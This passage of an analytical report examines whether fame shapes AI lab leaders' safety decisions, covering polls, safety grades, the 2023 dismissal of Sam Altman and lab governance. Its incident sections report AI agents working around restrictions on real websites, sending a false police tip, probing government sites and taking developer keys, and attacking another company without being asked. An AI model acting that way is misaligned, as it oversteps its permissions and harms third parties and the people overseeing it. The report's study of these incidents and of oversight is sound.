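| Musk | 98% familiar | 34% favourable, 47% unfavourable | *Time* issue | Infamous on balance, with many admirers |
| Zuckerberg | 82% gave an opinion | 34% favourable, 49% unfavourable | *Time* issue | Infamous |
| Altman | 69% familiar | 18% favourable, 28% unfavourable | *Time* issue | Closer to infamy than celebrity |
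| Amodei | 50% familiar | 12% favourable, 13% unfavourable | *Time* issue | Divided |
| Hassabis | Strong among followers of science and technology | Mostly warm | Nobel Prize; *Time* issue | Celebrity to a narrower audience |
| Liang | Low | Little evidence | *Nature* list | Not a celebrity in the US |

The table omits self-promotion because measuring it would require counting each leader's press releases, interviews and posts. The first five leaders all give interviews, and Musk also posts very often on X, the social network his company owns.

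### The labs' safety records

The most recent broad rating of the labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July. Seven outside experts used evidence up to June 3 to grade nine companies in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

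These grades have two weaknesses for a study of celebrity. First, the experts relied mainly on public information and could not check the companies' claims, so a secretive lab and a careless one may get the same grade. Second, the index gives credit when a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a leader famous for such warnings raises the lab's grade whatever the lab does in private. That measure and another, on whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, belong to the area called information sharing. Leaving out that area and averaging the other five grades does not change the order of the six labs here, so these two measures do not seem to have distorted the ranking.

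All the labs except DeepSeek have published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a lab will apply as its models become more capable. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if danger approached. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to a decision about release.

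Every lab has also had incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. But Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* reported that one model had sent a false tip to a police website on unsolved murders, and that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

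OpenAI's agents did similar things that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online, without being asked. An OpenAI model had earlier attacked the AI startup Hugging Face.

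Other labs' best-known failures are of different kinds. Families have sued Google, as well as OpenAI, over deaths they say chatbots encouraged. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passages. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and xAI apologised. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open on the internet.

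How a lab responded to these incidents, and how quickly, is better evidence about its leader than how many it disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed many of theirs after reviewing their own records, and a lab that never looked would have had nothing to disclose, so ranking the labs by incident count would be wrong.

| Lab | Overall grade | Published framework | Examples of incidents | Restraint with a visible cost |
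|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes, with a weakened pause pledge | Unintended actions on real websites | Lost a Pentagon contract; paused some training |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes, with a weakened pause pledge | Attack on Hugging Face; agents on federal websites; lawsuits over deaths | Two training pauses; a slower release |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes, with a weakened pause pledge | Lawsuits against Google over deaths | No clear example |
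| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes, with a weakened pause pledge | Chatbot rules on children | No clear example |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes, but not tied to release decisions | Antisemitic posts | No clear example |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | Exposed database of chats | No clear example |

### Restraint that costs something

An assessor can judge whether an act of restraint is good evidence of caution by asking what the lab gave up, whether events had already forced the decision, and whether the lab had another reason for it.

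OpenAI's pauses meet these tests fairly well. Condon places the first in July, after the Hugging Face attack, but Axios's August 2026 article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) on August 18. The second pause was broader. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

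OpenAI paused training without waiting for its rivals, even though it had weakened its pledge to do so. Each day of the pause gave competitors a chance to catch up, but the disruption to OpenAI's business was limited. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) notes that ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. Both pauses followed failures that were already attracting unwelcome attention, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an alarm but weaker evidence that it would stop before one. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities, which is closer to acting in advance.

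Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute, it had lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

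Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares is harder to count as restraint. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, he said "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out a listing that year, citing the work needed on safety. Giving up a chance to raise tens of billions of dollars would normally be a serious sacrifice.

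But there were other reasons to wait. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that the company had warned in June that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Six months earlier, Rogelberg's *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (2025) quoted Altman as saying that running a public company might be "really annoying". The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reports that he was holding out for a higher valuation and that advisers recommended a delay because technology shares were volatile. Altman may also have been sincere about safety, but a leader with no concern for safety could have made the same decision, so an assessor can learn very little from it.

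The blanks in the table's last column may also be misleading, because a lab that announces a pause gets credit for it, while one that quietly cancels a dangerous project does not.

### Why six leaders cannot settle it

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of leaders and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences between each leader's two ranks. With six leaders, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35.

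The table ranks the leaders by public attention in the US and by their labs' grades in the index, with the worst grade first. If fame made labs less safe, the two rankings would be similar. Ranking Hassabis below Amodei in fame is a guess.

| Leader | Fame rank | Risk rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Zuckerberg | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Altman | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Amodei | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Hassabis | 5 | 4 | 1 |
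| Liang | 6 | 1 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 36, which gives a correlation of −0.03, practically zero. Swapping Amodei and Hassabis in the fame ranking raises it only to 0.09, but leaving out Liang and reranking the other five raises it to 0.7. Someone could therefore support either side of the argument about whether fame is dangerous by choosing whether to include Liang.

Neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Six leaders can be ordered in 720 ways, and a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to meet that standard, so the two rankings can differ by no more than two swaps between neighbours. With five leaders, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be significant.

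Including more leaders would reduce the role of chance but would not remove the other differences between the labs. DeepSeek works under Chinese regulation and has less access to advanced chips. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors. The leaders also have different amounts of voting control. Any of these differences could affect safety, and six cases are too few to adjust for them all.

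The ranking also uses attention rather than celebrity, because the polls differ too much to rank all six leaders by how warmly the public views them. This makes the 0.7 figure even harder to interpret. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose labs got the lowest grades of the five, are also widely disliked, and harm from their products may have contributed to both the grades and the dislike.

### Following one leader over time

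A better design compares the same leader at different times, because the person, country and company stay largely the same while the amount of praise changes.

The researcher would first list a leader's safety decisions and their dates, including releases, delays, changes to the safety framework and the number of days outside testers had with each model. Someone who does not know when the press praised the leader should score how cautious each decision was. The researcher would then compare the decisions made before and after each burst of praise, using a definition of "burst" fixed in advance, for example any month with more than twice the leader's usual number of favourable articles.

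The comparison also needs rival labs, because the whole industry may be speeding up. Suppose a lab gave outside testers an average of 30 days per model in the year before its leader won an award and 20 days in the year after. If rivals cut their average from 28 days to 24 over the same period, 4 of the 10 lost days probably reflect the general trend, and the other 6 might be due to the award.

Even this estimate could be too low, because an award may also change what rivals do, as it did in Cho and Choi's study. If rivals cut their testing to catch up with the winner, some of those 4 days are also an effect of celebrity, and subtracting them leaves that part out.

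The best bursts of publicity for this comparison have little to do with the lab's recent conduct. Praise for a new model is a poor choice because the lab's decision to release the model caused the praise. *Time*'s 2025 issue is not much better, since it honoured five of the leaders at once and left few unhonoured rivals to compare them with. Hassabis's Nobel Prize is the most promising because an outside committee chose the date and the prize rewarded work on proteins that was several years old.

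The Nobel case also shows why the comparison with rivals matters. In February 2025, four months after the head of its AI lab won the prize, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that also retreated from bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Because labs across the industry made similar changes, Google's decision isn't evidence that the prize made him less cautious.

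The same method could test the effect of criticism, which Chatterjee and Hambrick had too few cases to study. OpenAI's pauses came during a burst of hostile coverage but also just after its models had escaped their limits, so either could have made the company stop. A useful test would need criticism unrelated to safety, such as the dispute over data centers, followed by a decision about a model.

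The researcher should also check whether the leader's decisions had started to change before the award. If testing was already getting shorter, the award did not start the decline, and the leader's unconventional conduct may have attracted the judges.

The main obstacle is the small number of decisions. A lab may release only a few major models a year, and each is more capable than the last, so 20 days of testing one year may not be equivalent to 20 days the next. Outsiders mostly see the decisions a leader wants them to see, but a director or regulator with access to a lab's internal records could also include the many smaller decisions that come before a release.

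## What the 2023 removal and return of Sam Altman shows

Outsiders rarely learn what happens when a lab's directors turn against a famous chief executive. The main exception is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, which makes it possible to examine whether his fame or something else led to his return.

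### Five days in November

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, its chairman and OpenAI's president. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

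On Friday, November 17, those four voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited reports that three more people had left, including the director of research.

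Many employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, the dismissal had put that sale in doubt, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks ended quickly.

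On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices, but the directors replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it too. The other three directors refused to resign and were prepared to see whether the staff would quit, while some investors looked into suing the board.

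Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, lost their seats. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and Larry Summers joined the fourth, D'Angelo, on the new board. In Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee, so nobody knows how many would have left if he had not returned.

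### Why the directors say they acted

The former directors say they could not rely on what Altman told them. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified there was "no single cause" for the removal but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her most striking example, reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Perhaps nobody at the company expected the product to matter so much, but directors can't judge the risks of a product they don't know about.

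McCauley similarly said that the nonprofit structure, which she had thought could resist pressure from investors, worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

Sutskever gave the most detailed account and was the most critical of the board's conduct. In an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had to wait until enough directors left that most of the board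 was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they named. One allegation directly concerned safety. At the trial, an opposing lawyer contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo covered the matter, but he admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

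Murati did have first-hand knowledge. When lawyers asked her whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always", according to The Standard. Her answer supports the general complaint, though not every story in the memo.

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) says the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, and that some directors had seen the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Sutskever and Amodei now run competing companies, which gives them a motive to think badly of Altman. The investigation is also not fully independent of the directors' testimony, because Sutskever is an important source for both.

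### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In a summary of the findings released in March 2024, OpenAI said the directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety, security or the pace of development. OpenAI's account contradicts the popular story that a cautious board tried to stop a reckless leader.

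Trust and safety are hard to separate, however, because directors who doubt a chief executive's account of a launch can't rely on what that person says about its safety either. Sutskever connected the two in his memo, accusing Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The review shows that no particular dangerous product prompted the dismissal, but the dispute could still have had a bearing on safety.

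In its review, WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons, though this does not establish that those reasons were correct. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting him respond.

OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but jurors at the trial saw messages in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should join the new board (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

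### Altman's answer and the verdict

Most of this testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk owned a competitor and wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to present Altman as a liar. In cross-examination, they cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said Altman misled or lied to others.

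Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He attributed the conflict with the directors to misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He called the dismissal a betrayal and criticised how the directors had handled it.

Others at OpenAI defended him. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always seemed honest in their direct dealings. Taylor said Altman had been forthright with the new board about his outside investments. Both statements are consistent with what the former directors said, because a chief executive may be candid with some people and not others, or become more careful after losing the job once.

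On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether Altman had deceived his directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him.

### What each explanation would predict

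Altman was a celebrity in his industry. During the crisis, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described him as Silicon Valley's most in-demand voice on the promise and dangers of AI. He was less well known to the general public.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman unanimously a year after ChatGPT had made the company famous. If fame protects chief executives, it should have made the directors reluctant to do this, especially when the company was doing well, but it didn't. Sutskever had waited for the right moment, but he waited because too many directors were Altman's friends, not because the public admired Altman.

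Altman's fame could still have made his dismissal impossible to sustain, but so could the share sale, Microsoft's offer, personal loyalty or the directors' silence about their reasons. The table lists the evidence we should expect if each had been the main cause.

| Explanation | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|
| Celebrity | Staff, investors or customers who knew Altman mainly from the press thought OpenAI would fail without him |
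| Share sale | Employees with more stock to sell were keener to bring him back |
| Microsoft's leverage | The threat to leave grew after the job offer, and the directors gave in because it was believable |
| Personal loyalty | Close colleagues left immediately, before anyone had offered them a job |
| Unexplained decision | People with little attachment to Altman opposed the directors because they had heard no good reason for the dismissal |

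### Evidence that separates them

The fact that 97% of the staff signed the letter barely helps us choose among these explanations. Employees would have signed it if they admired Altman, wanted to sell their shares, distrusted the board or were afraid of being the only one on their team not to sign. Altman's return also fits all five explanations equally well.

Murati's and Sutskever's signatures are more informative, because Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had written the memo and voted to dismiss him. They probably hadn't come to trust him over a weekend, so a signature on the letter doesn't show that the signer trusted Altman. Sutskever called his own reversal "a Hail Mary" to keep the company from being destroyed. He held a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year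 gathering proof* (2026), but he testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

The first resignations seem to have been motivated by loyalty, or at least by anger on Altman's behalf. Brockman and the three others left on Friday, two days before Microsoft made its general offer, so the offer can't explain their decisions. But they were only four people, and all could easily have found work elsewhere, so we can't infer from their resignations why hundreds of others signed on Monday.

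For many of the others, money probably mattered a great deal. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Split equally among the 770 employees, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted out of financial self-interest alone. A former employee who had signed the letter called this a lie in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, and said that colleagues had discussed the sale at length and that many "didn't really trust Sam even back then".

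That account comes from one anonymous person, who also said that many had signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. But other staff said similar things. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes an employee who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee described the threat to join Microsoft as "sort of a bluff". A bluff makes sense if staff wanted to sell their shares, because carrying out the threat would have destroyed the shares' value. The best test would be to compare how much stock each employee held with how early they signed, but nobody appears to have published those figures.

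Microsoft's role is easier to establish. Its offer came on Sunday, and OpenAI employees threatened to quit en masse on Monday. In their letter, quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, they said Microsoft had promised places for everyone. Without that promise, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs individually, and the directors could have waited more safely. Fortune (2023) concluded that the offer forced the board's hand. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of OpenAI's work without the directors.

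Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's company. He would have had the same reason to offer a job to any leader whom valuable researchers were likely to follow, famous or not.

The directors' silence weakened their position. Employees who signed the letter complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations, according to PYMNTS. Nadella, who had $13 billion at stake and no personal reason to want a change of directors, said he couldn't get clear answers either, and called the episode "amateur city". Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, promised to investigate how they had reached their decision. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, which would have done little to reassure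 undecided employees.

Even a fuller explanation, with the evidence published in 2023, might not have saved the directors. Altman kept his job when the memos and testimony became public in 2026. This is only weak evidence, because by then he had a different board and most of the accusations were years old.

### Where fame might still have mattered

The best evidence that celebrity mattered concerns investors rather than staff. Fortune (2023) wrote during the crisis that venture capital firms had put hundreds of millions of dollars into "a Sam-led OpenAI" and would probably lack confidence in the team without Altman and Brockman. If fame had persuaded investors that Altman was irreplaceable, the employees' shares would have been worth more while he was in charge and less once he left. Celebrity would then have helped cause the staff's actions even if they acted purely for money.

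Investors had other reasons for their view, however. Altman had raised billions of dollars for OpenAI, a track record that counts as reputation rather than celebrity. Fortune also treated Brockman's departure as a serious loss, although he was much less famous. And with nearly all the staff threatening to leave, investors would have had good reason to doubt the company's value no matter who ran it.

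Most likely, loyalty and anger started the revolt, the share sale gave many more people a reason to join it, and Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. The directors gave undecided employees little reason to take their side. Fame may have strengthened several of these causes, but they can explain the revolt without it. To find out how much fame added, we would have to compare OpenAI with a lab that dismissed an obscure chief executive in similar circumstances, with a share sale pending and a rich partner offering jobs to the staff, and there is no known case like that.

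One failure is enough, however, to show that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to control them. OpenAI's directors had that right, no shareholder could outvote them, and the law firm that reviewed their decision agreed that they had been entitled to make it. They still had to reverse it within a week, and most of them lost their seats. On a podcast in 2024, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

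It is much harder to say whether OpenAI became less safe as a result. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. Later that year, Campbell learned that her own team would be dissolved. But she also described a gradual shift from research to commercial products during her years there, and competition could have caused that under any chief executive.

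## Who can overrule the leaders of frontier AI labs

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and did, but they had to take him back within a week. To judge who controls a lab, we therefore need to know what powers its governing documents grant and whether anyone has used them against the leader's wishes. The powers that matter most for safety are deciding whether a model is ready for release, stopping a release, removing the leader, and changing the rules for these decisions.

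Meta and xAI each have one man who can decide almost everything. Google DeepMind's leader answers to a parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created an outside check on their leaders, but neither check has publicly blocked a release.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI research. If it has, they write a report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, reads the report and recommends releasing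 the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.

OpenAI's advisers can't block a release. The chief executive or designee appoints them for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and can act without them. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" and expects its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's stated reason for the short terms is that they bring in fresh views. But an adviser who wants to be reappointed has to stay on good terms with the person receiving the advice, and Park and colleagues found that chief executives already hear plenty of flattery from colleagues.

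OpenAI's rules limit what its chief executive may approve. The company commits not to release a model above the "High" danger threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to have safeguards even during development for a model above the "Critical" threshold. However, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

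These rules now apply to a model that OpenAI considers very dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. After these steps, the chief executive still appears to make the final decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the next day, says Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

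### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

The main check on that decision is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the other 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), called this arrangement unusual.

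The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. In February 2025, OpenAI told governments that this committee could delay a release (OpenAI, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in order to restructure, later made that power part of an agreement with the state. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. No other lab has published anything closer to an independent veto, meaning that someone who does not report to the chief executive can delay or stop a release.

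OpenAI's published procedure makes the committee seem less powerful than it is. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from six months before the agreement, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but only the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to that older procedure. Staff who relied on the older procedure might not realise that the committee can halt a release.

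The agreements with California and Delaware also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions it counts from OpenAI. The rule should help a director who wants to delay a profitable model, but it would do less to stop one who wants to release it, because almost any release can be defended as good for the mission. A director could argue, for example, that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of careless rivals.

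There is no public record of the committee halting a release. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, acting on concerns its researchers had raised, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The delay shows that staff can get a release postponed when management agrees with them, but not what would happen if Altman wanted to go ahead and the committee did not.

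Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. This is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman, but the outcome mostly supports his view.

The committee also depends on what the company tells it. It can't halt a release it doesn't know about, and OpenAI didn't tell its earlier directors about ChatGPT before releasing it in 2022. The committee's right to demand reports should help if its members know which ones to ask for. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company like this is governed because it has to publish so little.

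### Two OpenAI boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI identified Bret Taylor as chair of both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's when it announced that the Foundation had appointed two directors in July 2026 and Paul Christiano in September, though press reports conflict on who chairs the boards.

Most of the other directors sit on both boards too. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also joined the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince were appointed to both boards in July 2026, while Christiano joined only the Foundation's. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

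Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI met this condition about a month before the deadline by appointing Christiano. He and Kolter attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

Christiano's background makes him a more promising check than a typical outside director. The OpenAI Foundation says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests, and advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI. He can probably tell when a test result is worse than management makes it sound. But if a dispute went to the full Foundation board, he and Kolter could lose nine votes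 to two.

One advantage of overlapping boards is that directors of the company hear about problems that directors of a separate charity might miss. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". The disadvantage is that the same people must ask on one board whether a model is too dangerous and on the other whether the business can afford to delay it. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

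The Foundation also gains when the company grows. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and the Foundation will receive many more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That money would go to charity, so a director who isn't greedy could still approve a release because they sincerely believe a larger company will mean more medical research.

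The company's directors could dismiss Altman, or the Foundation could replace them with people who would. This is much like the position in 2023. Altman now has one vote among many on each board, and few of the directors who tried to dismiss him remain. The new agreements don't stop employees from threatening to leave or investors from siding with a leader they trust.

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on changes to the *Preparedness Framework* after hearing from the advisory group, unless the board reverses the decision, so the person the rules are supposed to restrain can loosen them. OpenAI wrote the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy American and European law, and it must show the safety committee any important changes and publish them within 30 days. Changing the Foundation's own powers is harder, because OpenAI must first notify the attorneys general of California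 and Delaware, which gives them time to object or go to court.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US stock-market regulator in October, describes a division of power between a trust and the seven co-founders.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors (four of the seven, according to Stokel-Walker). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trust could elect was to rise gradually.

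Anthropic says it created the trust because public benefit status was not enough. That status lets directors put the public's interests ahead of profit but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The trustees are meant to supply the missing accountability. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, they should have no financial interest in Anthropic's growth, because they are not allowed to own its shares directly.

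A company owned by the seven founders holds one "Class F" share, which always carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Members of the public can buy shares with one vote each, but the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on everything except the trust's four board seats.

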